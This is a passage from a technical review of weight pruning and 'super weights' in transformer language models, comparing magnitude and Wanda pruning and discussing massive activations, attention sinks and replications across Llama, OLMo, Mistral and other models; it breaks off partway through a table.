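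The best-designed control comes from a paper on another subject, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which deleted 1,000 targeted weights in each model and used a random set for comparison. Within each matrix, the experimenters sorted all weights into ten equal groups by magnitude, then randomly drew as many weights from each group as the targeted set had in that group. The two sets therefore had the same number of weights, the same distribution across matrices and roughly the same magnitudes.

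The control matches mass least closely among the largest weights. In a large Gaussian matrix, two weights in the top tenth can differ more than tenfold in mass, so a test of large weights would need finer groups at the top. Because the control is designed to match magnitudes, it cannot be used to compare large weights with small ones.

Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, compares magnitude with random deletion at 30%, 50% and 70%. Faumi removed whole MLP neurons and whole attention heads from GPT-2, so the result doesn't isolate individual weights, but it shows that low-magnitude neurons can matter in ways that perplexity doesn't reflect. The model had to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. After Faumi deleted the 30% of neurons with the lowest magnitude, GPT-2 chose the right name only 17.7% of the time, far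 below the 50% expected from guessing. All 26 attention heads that normally perform the task were still in place, but the heads that normally copy the correct name now made the model less likely to choose it. Judged by perplexity, this model was less damaged than one with randomly deleted heads (74.6 against 140.1).

### Small weights on large inputs

The main objection to ranking by size is the one behind Wanda: a small weight can matter if its input is large. Sun and colleagues measure the size of each input over the tokens of a calibration text, so the full score is

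$$S_{ij}=|w_{ij}|\cdot\|x_j\|_2,\qquad \|x_j\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t x_{j,t}^2},$$

where $x_{j,t}$ is the value of input $j$ at token $t$. The square of the score is exactly the squared error, summed over the tokens, that deleting this one weight would cause in the output.

Suppose a neuron has two weights, 0.03 and 0.01. Over four tokens, the first input takes the values 1, −1, 1 and 1, and the second takes 6, −8, 0 and 0. The input norms are 2 and 10, so the Wanda scores (weight magnitude times input norm) are 0.06 and 0.10. Magnitude pruning would delete the 0.01 weight, giving a squared error of $0.10^2=0.0100$. Wanda deletes the 0.03 weight instead, giving a squared error of $0.06^2=0.0036$.

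The weakness of Wanda's score is that it treats each weight separately. In the example, the errors from deleting each weight alone sum to 0.0136, but deleting both together causes an error of 0.0220, because the two inputs have the same sign wherever both are nonzero and their errors reinforce each other.

Sun and colleagues ran 128 text sequences through each model, scored the weights one layer at a time, and deleted the lowest-scoring half of each row. They computed each later layer's input norms from the outputs of the already pruned layers before it. With half the weights deleted and no retraining, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 7.26 under Wanda, compared with 17.29 under plain magnitude pruning. The figures were 6.15 and 20.21 for LLaMA-13B, and 4.57 and 5.90 for LLaMA-65B. Even with one calibration sequence instead of 128, Wanda kept the perplexity of LLaMA-7B below 7.7.

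Wanda changes both the score and the comparison group, and Sun and colleagues tested the two separately in LLaMA-7B at 50%:

| Weights ranked within | By magnitude | By Wanda's score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix | 17.29 | 7.95 |
| Each row (one output) | 13.41 | 7.26 |
| Each column (one input) | 8.86 | 8.86 |

The last row has the same value twice because all the weights in a column multiply the same input, so the two scores rank them identically. That row is also the simplest evidence for the objection. Ranking by magnitude within columns uses no information about the inputs, yet it avoids 60% of the extra loss that ranking across the matrix causes, probably because it leaves half the weights on every input. Ranking across the whole matrix can delete nearly all the weights on an input whose weights are small, even if that input is strong.

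The table also shows that removing less mass does not always do less damage. All the methods delete the same number of weights, and ranking by magnitude across the matrix removes the least mass but does the most damage.

The contrast is even larger in Pythia-12B. Deleting its smallest 10% of weights multiplied its perplexity by 15, although under the Gaussian baseline those weights hold only about 0.05% of the mass. Deleting the same number with Wanda left perplexity at 8.59, the same as in the intact model, and deleting 30% with Wanda raised it only to 8.85. So most of the weights in Pythia's smallest tenth may well be dispensable, but some are essential, and those can't be identified by their size.

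Later work has confirmed that plain magnitude pruning is a poor method for large language models and has improved on Wanda. *Thanos* reports that methods using calibration data consistently do better than magnitude pruning. *Pruner-Zero* (2024) searched automatically for a better scoring formula and reports that deleting 50% of LLaMA-7B's weights raised perplexity by 1.27, compared with 1.58 for Wanda. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) notes that the calibration data and how the deletions are divided among layers also affect the result. For example, Sun and colleagues, who applied Shapley values to pruning, deleted 70% of LLaMA-7B's weights with Wanda and found that perplexity fell from 70.84 to 34.95 when they deleted fewer weights from the layers that contributed most.

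Wanda still outperforms magnitude pruning in newer models, but pruning harms these models more than older ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* found that removing half the weights with Wanda tripled perplexity to 53.1, while magnitude pruning raised it to 2,583.

### From "half can go" to "half do nothing"

As more of the small weights are deleted, performance often stays nearly flat at first and then collapses. This pattern would appear even if every unit of mass mattered equally, so being able to delete half the small weights doesn't show that they do nothing.

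Close to zero, the density of the weights is nearly constant. Call it $f(0)$, for weights scaled to a variance of 1. The smallest fraction $p$ of the weights then lies within $t=p/(2f(0))$ of zero, and its share of the mass is

$$\int_{-t}^{t}z^2 f(0)\,dz=\frac{2f(0)\,t^3}{3}=\frac{p^3}{12\,f(0)^2}\approx0.52\,p^3,$$

where the last step uses the Gaussian density. Doubling the number of deleted weights multiplies the deleted mass by eight. The first 20% of the weights hold about 0.4% of the mass, and the next 30% hold almost 7%. A 1% tolerance on task scores would easily hide the first deletion and might not hide the second. The turning point that Jaiswal and colleagues found therefore does not require a separate class of large weights in which the knowledge is stored.

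The curves at higher sparsity allow a rough test of whether damage increases with the mass of the weights deleted. In the table below, the 70% figures come from the Shapley-value paper and the others come from the paper that introduced Wanda.

| Weights deleted | Share of mass, smallest first | LLaMA-7B, magnitude | LLaMA-7B, Wanda | LLaMA-65B, magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.68 | 5.68 | 3.56 |
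| 50% | 7% | 17.29 | 7.26 | 5.90 |
| 60% | 13% | about 600 | 10.66 | 9.34 |
| 70% | 22% | 48,426 | 70.84 | not given |
| 80% | 35% | about 100,000 | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |

In LLaMA-65B, deleting the smallest half of the weights raised the loss by 0.51 per token, and deleting the next 10% raised it by another 0.46. The second deletion did more than four times as much damage per weight but nearly the same damage per unit of mass, since the two groups hold 7.1% and 5.7% of the mass under the Gaussian baseline. The smallest 60% of weights therefore matter about as much as their mass would suggest. This comparison uses only two points on one curve, and the deletions covered attention as well as MLP matrices.

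In LLaMA-7B, by contrast, deleting the smallest half of the weights raised the loss by 1.1, and deleting the next 10% raised it by about another 3.5, even though that 10% holds less mass. One explanation is that the somewhat larger weights matter more per unit of mass. Another is that a model already missing half its weights is more fragile. Deleting only the 50% to 60% band from an intact model would distinguish the two, but smallest-first experiments never do this, because each larger deletion includes all the smaller ones.

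Sengupta and colleagues fitted curves of this kind with a formula that they call a pruning law,

$$L=L_0\,P_0\,(1-r)^{\alpha},$$

where $L_0$ is the intact model's score, $r$ the fraction removed, $\alpha$ the rate of decline and $P_0$ a correction for behaviour at small $r$. For the deletion of individual weights they used SparseGPT, a method that also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, and obtained $\alpha=0.47$ and $P_0=1.22$. The fit predicts that a model keeps 88% of its score after losing half its weights.

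The same fit predicts that deleting any share of the weights below about 35% will raise a model's score above its original level. Sengupta and colleagues recognise this as an artefact of fitting a power law to a curve that starts flat. The law describes the decline once scores start to fall, so it cannot show whether the weights deleted before then were useless.

The separate fits for each type of task, which pool three pruning methods, show performance declining slowly for reasoning ($\alpha=0.22$) and quickly for answering questions about a passage ($\alpha=2.42$). Some of that difference comes from the scoring. The reasoning tests are multiple choice, with two or four options, and guessing would score about 35% on average. The intact models average 62%, so a model that only guessed would still keep 56% of the intact score. The fitted law gives 57% of the intact score at 90% deletion, so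 by then the models are probably doing little more than guessing.

Deleting small weights does more harm on harder tasks. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) found that models could lose 10% to 15% of their weights, smallest first, without much harm on easy tasks, but that the harm grew steadily with task difficulty. LLaMA-2-7B shows the same pattern, even when the weights to delete are chosen using Wanda. Deleting half of its weights lowered its average on seven common-sense and reading tests from 59.7% to 56.2%, while its MMLU score fell from 52.1% to 39.3%, a loss of nearly half its margin over guessing.

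## Deleting one weight in Llama-7B

Llama-7B, the smallest of the language models Meta released in early 2023, has about 6.7 billion weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of these weights to zero, and the model began to write gibberish. They called that weight a "super weight" and traced part of the damage to one very large value in the residual stream.

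### One weight against 7,000

Yu and colleagues compared deleting only the super weight with deleting the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight. They measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) and web pages (C4), and its accuracy without worked examples on seven tests of language and reasoning.

| Llama-7B | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 | Average accuracy |
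|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.11% |
| Without the super weight | 1,211 | 764 | 35.14% |
| Without the 7,000 other largest weights | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.22% |

On WikiText-2, deleting the super weight added 5.36 to the loss per token, while deleting the 7,000 other weights added 0.07. The increase per deleted weight was more than 500,000 times as large for the super weight.

The paper slightly overstates the damage when it describes accuracy without the super weight as no better than guessing. It estimates that guessing would score around 30% on average. Accuracy fell to almost nothing only on LAMBADA (from 73.5% to 0.5%), where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. On PIQA, which has two-option questions about everyday physics, the damaged model still scored 59.9%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

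Deleting the 7,000 other weights does far less damage than deleting the super weight, but it still raises perplexity by 7%, which is out of proportion to their number, about one in a million of the model's weights. The damage is probably also out of proportion to their share of the mass. If all the weights followed a single Gaussian, the largest 7,000 would hold about 0.003% of the mass. For their damage per unit of mass to be as low as that of the smallest half of this model's weights, they would need to hold about 0.45%, which would make their typical size about 65 standard deviations. The paper doesn't give their combined mass or compare deleting them with deleting 7,000 randomly chosen weights.

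The control also confirms that size alone doesn't make a weight critical. Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, yet deleting all 7,000 lowered average accuracy by less than one point. The largest drop was 3.6 points, on LAMBADA.

### An earlier case in BERT

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues had already found in *BERT Busters* (2021) that changing a few dozen numbers could severely damage a transformer. These numbers were in BERT's normalisation step, LayerNorm, which also multiplies every coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. They looked for coordinates whose scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers, and found two in BERT-base. Setting the scaling factors and biases of those two coordinates to zero in all 12 layers, 48 numbers in total, raised the loss from 2.30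 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31.

Another test measured how much of this was due to size. Deleting the same number of LayerNorm weights raised the loss to 3.42 when they were chosen by the size of the bias alone, and to 2.74 when they were chosen by the size of the scaling factor. Deleting large weights did more damage than deleting random ones, but deleting large weights at the same coordinate in every layer did the most.

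BERT could also learn to do without these coordinates. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both after fine-tuning the model for a task, its scores on nine test sets fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points, but when they disabled them before fine-tuning, no score fell by more than 2.9 points.

The paper includes one experiment on MLP weights, which are separate from LayerNorm weights. In the largest GPT-2 model tested, deleting everything that the MLPs in every layer write to one coordinate of the residual stream removed 0.024% of the weights and raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2. Disabling six coordinates at once multiplied the perplexity by more than 300. Each coordinate involved well over 100,000 weights, so this is much weaker evidence of concentration than the Llama-7B result.

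### How one weight produces a massive activation

The super weight of Llama-7B is at row 3968, column 7003 of the down projection in layer 2 (counting from 0), so it connects hidden neuron 7003 to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream. Yu and colleagues explain its effect in four steps.

1. The gate and up projections multiply their outputs together, and for one neuron the product is unusually large. This typically happens at the first token of the text.
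2. The down projection multiplies this large value by the super weight.
3. The result is so large that it dominates everything else the MLP writes to that coordinate.
4. The residual stream carries the value through the later layers.

For token $i$, the output at coordinate $j$ is a sum over the hidden neurons, and one term outweighs the rest:

$$Y_{ij}=\sum_k X_{ik}W_{jk}\;\approx\;X_{ik^*}W_{jk^*}.$$

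Here $X$ holds the hidden values, $W$ is the down projection and $k^*$ is the neuron with the large value. The resulting entry in the residual stream is a massive activation, which the paper calls a super activation.

Some invented numbers show why the weight and the hidden value it multiplies both have to be large. Suppose a typical weight is 0.02 and a typical hidden value is 0.1. If their signs are random, the 11,008 products in one row add up to about 0.2. If one neuron has a value of 1,000 and its weight is 2, their product is 2,000. An ordinary weight of 0.02 on the same neuron contributes 20, and a weight of 3 on an ordinary neuron contributes 0.3. The last case would explain how a weight larger than the super weight can be harmless to delete.

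When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight, the massive activation shrank by 75%. The approximation above is therefore good but not exact, and other products must supply the remaining quarter. Later work found that in the closely related Llama-2-7B, at least two neurons write to the same few coordinates.

### The search procedure

The same reasoning gives a way to find super weights. The experimenter runs one prompt through the model and records, for each layer, the largest value entering the down projection and the largest value leaving it. In Llama-7B, the input has its spike in layer 2 at position 7003, and the output has one in the same layer at position 3968. The input position gives the column of the super weight and the output position gives the row. (The caption of the paper's figure has these the wrong way round. The matrix has only 4,096 rows, so 7003 can only be a column.)

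Each pass finds one weight, so to find more, the experimenter deletes that weight and repeats the search until the largest activations have shrunk. Yu and colleagues found one to six super weights in each model they list, and *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* has since checked the finding in six models.

The paper states that super weights are always in a down projection and always in an early layer. The search looks only at down projections, so the claim about down projections is partly a result of the method. The search would also miss a weight that was critical for some reason other than causing a spike. The claim about early layers conflicts with the paper's own list, which includes a weight in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, a 32-layer model. Apple, where most of the team worked, says more cautiously in its summary that super weights are "typically" in an early layer.

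### Massive activations as constants

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described these large values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, several months before the super-weight paper appeared. They count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in the same hidden state. In Llama-2-7B, they found at most four among roughly 40,000 values. These were all in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averaged about 2,557, while the median was 0.2. The massive activations appear abruptly after the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

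To test whether the model needs them, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed their values at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation continue:

| Change to the massive activations | Llama-2-7B, perplexity | Llama-2-7B, accuracy | Llama-2-13B, perplexity | Llama-2-13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
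| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The model evidently depends on the massive activations, but a fixed number works as well as their original values. They act as biases, which are constants that a model adds regardless of the input. Deleting part of a model can therefore be catastrophic even if that part carried almost no information about the text.

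*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains what these constants do to later layers. The normalisation before each block divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. In Llama-2-7B, two of the 4,096 coordinates average 2,557 and −1,507, and at those values the divisor is about 46. An ordinary value of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004, and the two massive values become about 55 and −32, so later layers receive nearly the same vector at this token for every text.

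Many attention heads then direct most of their attention to that token, an effect called an attention sink. Qiu, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, proposes that outliers have a broader function, where a few of them combine with normalisation to rescale all the other components.

### Restoring the activation without the weight

To test how much of the damage comes from losing the massive activation, Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight and then restored the activation at the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35.14% to 50.09%, which recovered about 43% of the accuracy lost to the deletion. (The paper's text gives 49.94% and 42%.) Perplexity on WikiText-2 was still 721 after the restoration. Measured by the loss, the restoration undid only about 10% of the damage on both WikiText-2 and C4.

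The accuracy figure may also be too high. On two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the restored model's scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, at 56.93% and 70.01%. On LAMBADA, it scored only 12.79%, compared with 73.51% for the intact model. A copying error seems a more likely explanation for the two matches than coincidence. Without HellaSwag and Winogrande, the recovery falls from 43% to 31%.

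Yu and colleagues conclude that the massive activation accounts for only part of the super weight's effect. This is plausible, because the weight multiplies neuron 7003 at every token, not just where the spike occurs. Another possible explanation is that the experiment restored only one massive activation per text. A text can contain several, as in Llama-2-7B, where the first full stop also has them, and the others would have stayed too small. The experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues doesn't show which explanation is right, because they left the super weight in place when they set the activations to their averages.

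Yu and colleagues expected attention sinks to disappear with the super weight, but the sinks persisted. This may be because the activation fell by only 75%. If the activation in Llama-7B was about as large as the one in Llama-2-7B, the remaining quarter would be around 640, which is still thousands of times the median. Normalisation removes the overall size of the vector, so the first token would still look very different from the others, though its normalised vector would change slightly if one massive coordinate had shrunk and another had not.

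### The shift toward common words

Deleting the super weight also changed which words the model predicted. Over 500 LAMBADA prompts, the average probability roughly doubled for "the", rose fivefold for a full stop and rose tenfold for a comma. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

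Yu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that super weights suppress stopwords, which are very common words and punctuation marks with little meaning. The shift could equally occur because the model can no longer use the context and predicts the most common tokens instead. The perplexity of 1,211 fits this explanation. It is far below the 32,000 that uniform guessing over Llama's vocabulary would give, so the damaged model's predictions still reflect, to some extent, which tokens are common. Comparing the shift with the one caused by an equally harmful deletion elsewhere would show whether it is specific to the super weight.

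The researchers also enlarged the super weight, multiplying it by factors of up to 3. With the best factor, Llama-7B's average accuracy rose from 70.12% to 70.51%. The gains in Llama-13B, Llama-30B and Mistral-7B were between 0.04 and 0.10 percentage points. Gains this small could be due to chance, because the researchers picked the best factor for each model using the same tests that measured the gains.

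### Deleting whole neurons

In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh locate the critical part one step earlier, in the gate and up projections. They fed each model its start-of-text token and found the layer where the hidden values spike. The "massive weights" are the rows of the gate and up projections that feed the neurons with the largest values in that layer.

Setting both rows to zero makes a neuron's output exactly zero, because $\mathrm{SiLU}(0)=0$. This has the same effect as deleting the neuron's column from the down projection. In Llama-3-8B, silencing five neurons this way removes 40,960 weights, or 0.0005% of the model. The reverse test keeps those five neurons and silences the other 14,331 in the same layer, which removes about 117 million weights.

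| Model | Measure | Intact | Five neurons silenced | Only those five kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | 5.75 | 105 | 10.15 |
| | Accuracy | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | Perplexity | 2.68 | 11,136 | 3.47 |
| | Accuracy | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Perplexity | 1.41 | 1,786 | 2.47 |
| | Accuracy | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

The perplexities are for WikiText, and the accuracies are averages over five tests. In every model, keeping only the five neurons did far less harm than deleting them. In Llama models with up to 13 billion weights, keeping just one neuron in this layer kept accuracy nearly normal. The models with 70 billion weights or more needed about 30 neurons.

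The comparison is striking because, in the 8B model, the larger deletion removes nearly 3,000 times as many weights as the smaller one. The paper concludes that pre-training focuses mainly on massive weights, but that goes further than this evidence. Both deletions affect a single early layer, and the other layers keep all their ordinary neurons. The result shows which neurons matter most in that layer, which seems mainly to produce a constant, but it gives little evidence about where the rest of the model's knowledge is.

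### Why the hidden value becomes so large

*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traced the spike further back, finding that massive activations first appear in an early MLP and that the residual stream then carries them forward. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also attributes them to the MLP of one layer, and reports that the normalisation before that MLP regulates their size.

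Sun, Canziani and colleagues give a mathematical account for Llama-2-7B. At the tokens where the spike occurs, the SiLU function leaves the gate values almost unchanged. A hidden neuron's value is then roughly the product $(g\cdot h)(u\cdot h)$, where $h$ is the normalised input and $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's rows in the gate and up projections. For the critical neurons, these two rows point in almost the same direction. Calling that direction $s$, the neuron's contribution to a coordinate through a weight $w$ is about

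$$w\,\|g\|\,\|u\|\,(s\cdot h)^2 = w\,\|g\|\,\|u\|\,d\cos^2\theta .$$

The normalised vector $h$ has length $\sqrt d$, with $d=4096$, and $\theta$ is its angle to $s$. For a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so a perfectly aligned token would produce an output 4,096 times as large as a typical one. The paper also reports unusually large down-projection entries on these neurons, so the weight $w$ enlarges an already extreme value.

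The first token is the most likely to line up with $s$, because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns the token's vector toward $s$. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first. One or a few blocks near the end of the network cancel the spike by adding values of the opposite sign.

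Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this account. They tested the assumption about SiLU in six models and found that it held approximately only in Llama-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the values before and after SiLU had a cosine similarity of just 0.23. Their own explanation needs only one large coordinate in the MLP's input. If that coordinate has a large positive value $x$, the gate and up projections both grow in proportion to $x$, so their product grows with $x^2$. SiLU removes the neurons whose gate weight on that coordinate is negative, and the output approaches

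$$x^2\sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j,\qquad \alpha_j=W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}\,W_{\text{up}}^{(j,i)}\,\big\|W_{\text{down}}^{(:,j)}\big\|\ \text{ if } W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}>0,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $i$ is the input coordinate and $\omega_j$ is column $j$ of the down projection, scaled to length 1. In Llama-3.2-1B, the input coordinate is 894. In one example, its value at the first token was 8.8, and every other coordinate was below 2. One column accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared $\alpha_j$, and most of that column's length is in a few entries. Mao and colleagues then fed the MLP random inputs. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest value to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to either of two other coordinates.

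A further experiment suggests that coordinate 894 is not the only trigger for the attention sink. Setting it to −7.5 or lower at the first token reduced the share of attention going to that token from 0.89 to about 0.46, but the share stayed near 0.89 for all values down to −2.5, including zero. If the sink depended on a large positive value there, setting the coordinate to zero should have weakened it. The paper acknowledges that a few models may need an explanation involving several channels.

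For Llama-2-7B, the different methods agree closely on where the spike comes from:

| Source | What it looked for | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, Chen and colleagues | Massive activations | After the second layer, coordinates 1415 and 2533 |
| Yu and colleagues | Super weight | Second layer, row 2533 and column 7890 of the down projection |
| *House of Cards* | Neurons with the largest hidden values | Second layer, including neuron 7890 |
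| Mao and colleagues | Columns that dominate the spike | Second layer, columns 10411 and 7890 |

An and colleagues also found extreme down-projection weights in the second layer when they searched by size. But the searches in the table all relied on the same unusual activations, so their agreement doesn't rule out critical weights of other kinds.

### Models trained with smaller spikes

A trained model may rely on a massive activation even if a slightly different model would never have developed one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about seven billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and changed one design choice at a time. The standard version had a perplexity of 10.1 and a largest activation of 3,818. Adding a second normalisation after each block reduced the largest activation to 520 and perplexity to 9.8. A variant that also changed the normalisation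 inside attention had a largest activation of 92 and a perplexity of 10.0. Replacing the usual normalisation with a bounded function applied to each coordinate separately resulted in a largest activation of 153 and a perplexity of 10.0.

Changes to attention can have a similar effect. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a gate on the attention output lowered the largest activation in Pythia-410M from 643 to 157.

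Good language modelling therefore doesn't require activations in the thousands. Llama-7B depends on its super weight at least partly because of its architecture and training. These experiments changed how the models were built but did not delete individual weights, so a model with small activation spikes could still have a few essential weights.

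## The same test in other models

Llama-7B could be a special case. Yu and colleagues also ran their spike search on eight other models and published the positions of the super weights they found. Several groups have since repeated the deletions or searched newer models, some of which have a different kind of MLP.

### The directory of super weights

The eight other models are four more Llama models, Mistral-7B from Mistral AI, two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

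| Model | Super weights | Layers, counting from 0 | Rows of the down projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 | 2 | 3968 |
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2 | 2231 |
| Llama-30B | 3 | 3 and 10 | 5633 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 2533 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 3 | 4743 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 | 2070 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1 | 1764 |
| OLMo-7B | 4 | 1, 2, 7 and 24 | 269 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 2 and 4 | 525, 1113 and 1693 |

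In every model except Phi-3-mini, all the listed weights are in one row, so they write to a single coordinate of the residual stream. In Phi-3-mini, two hidden neurons each write to the same three coordinates. The 21 weights therefore write to only 11 coordinates, which suggests that the super weights within a model mostly help build the same massive activation.

Yu and colleagues also checked models after instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and suitable answers. In Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat, the super weights were at the same positions as in the original models.

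### Deleting the listed weights

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag of Amazon Web Services repeated the deletion in five models. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Easy and Winogrande. ARC-Easy has school science questions, mostly with four options. Winogrande has sentences with a gap and two possible words to fill it.

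| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% | 61.6% → 49.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | 67.5% → 62.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% | 73.5% → 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% | 75.3% → 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% | 73.9% → 48.2% |

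Perplexity rose at least 370-fold in every model, so the result isn't specific to Llama-7B. In Mistral-7B, deleting one weight was again enough to cause the increase. The infinite perplexities may partly reflect the 16-bit arithmetic of these runs, but the two models that had them also scored no better than guessing.

OLMo-7B is an exception. Its perplexity rose by a slightly larger factor than OLMo-1B's, but it lost only about a quarter of its margin over guessing on ARC-Easy, while OLMo-1B lost 94%. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to the format of the test. The experimenters take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write anything, and a badly damaged model can still rank four options sensibly.

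It is unclear why Subramanian and colleagues deleted only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues' directory lists for OLMo-7B in their replication. The source of the Llama-3-8B positions is also unclear, because they credit Yu and colleagues, whose directory has no entry for that model.

### The same positions for different texts

Yu and colleagues searched each model with a single prompt, so another text might have led to other weights. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages from WikiText-2 through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. (Their introduction gives 20 passages, but the methods and results give 1,000.) They found 58 different weights in total. Nine appeared for every passage, and the next most frequent appeared for only 63% of them. The list stopped changing after about 100 passages.

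This is good evidence that the main spikes come from the model rather than from a particular text, at least for text from Wikipedia, but it doesn't show that there are nine critical weights. The nine positions lie between layers 1 and 12, whereas the directory lists only two super weights for OLMo-1B, both in layer 1. Subramanian and colleagues deleted two weights in this model and did not test the nine one by one. They also describe the method inconsistently, since they say in the limitations section that the consistency test ranked weights by magnitude.

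### Weights chosen by size alone

Subramanian and colleagues then tried five models that are not in the directory: Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and three newer Llama models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). In each, they chose two weights by magnitude. Deleting them changed perplexity by less than 0.2% and accuracy by less than half a point. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so the deleted weights were not unusually small.

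They conclude from this that deleting super weights does not cause the same damage in all language models. (They give the number of models tested as six, nine and ten in different places, but the full results cover ten.) But the experiment changed the models and the search method together. All five models with positions credited to the spike search collapsed, all five with positions from the magnitude search survived, and no model in the results was tested with both. The null results therefore show that a weight's size doesn't identify it as critical, but those five models may still have critical weights, which a magnitude search could easily miss.

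### Searches by activation in newer models

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) later reported the missing test for one of the five models, Llama-3.2-1B. They searched the model for activation spikes and found four candidate weights, all in column 1417 of the layer 1 down projection. These weights connect one hidden neuron to four coordinates of the residual stream. With all four set to zero, the model produced repetitive and uninformative text. The evidence consists of sample outputs, but it contradicts the idea that Llama-3.2-1B has no critical weights.

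Su and colleagues also searched LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is derived from Llama-2-7B and accepts images as well as text. One of the two weights they found is at row 2533, column 7890, the same position as the super weight Yu and colleagues had found in Llama-2-7B. The super weight stayed there through training for chat and then for images.

In a much wider search, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The researchers added random noise to each model's input 100 times and ranked its neurons by how much their values changed on average. They then set the neurons to zero cumulatively, in order of rank, until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

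The search identifies critical "neurons" rather than single weights. Most of them belong to the down projection, where a neuron appears to mean one output of the matrix. Setting that output to zero has the same effect as deleting a whole row, which contains 8,192 weights in Llama-3.2-1B. The search therefore tests whether a model depends on a few coordinates, which is necessary but not sufficient for a super weight of the known kind.

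Four of the five models with null results have a close counterpart in this study:

| Model with a null result | Counterpart in Qin and colleagues | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity, WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Its instruction-tuned version | 4 | 17.7 → 1,580,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Its instruction-tuned version | 4 | 13.4 → 379,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3 | 17.6 → 281,000 |
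| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | The same model | 11 | 12.4 → 401 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | None | | |

The only Gemma results are from the first generation. Removing three neurons from Gemma-7B raised its perplexity to about $6\times10^{21}$. Guessing evenly among the 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would give a perplexity of 256,000, so the damaged model was concentrating its probability on wrong tokens.

The models differ greatly in how concentrated this dependence is. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Qin and colleagues had to remove 45 neurons, and perplexity rose only from 7.4 to 101. When they required a hundredfold increase instead of a tenfold one, the search failed to find a suitable set among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons. Yet three neurons were enough to raise the perplexity of the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 10 to 22,400. (The abstract of the paper credits a 72-billion-weight model with an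 increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude, but that figure belongs to Gemma-7B.)

The most informative experiment removed every possible subset of the four critical neurons in the two small Llama models:

| Critical neurons set to zero | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
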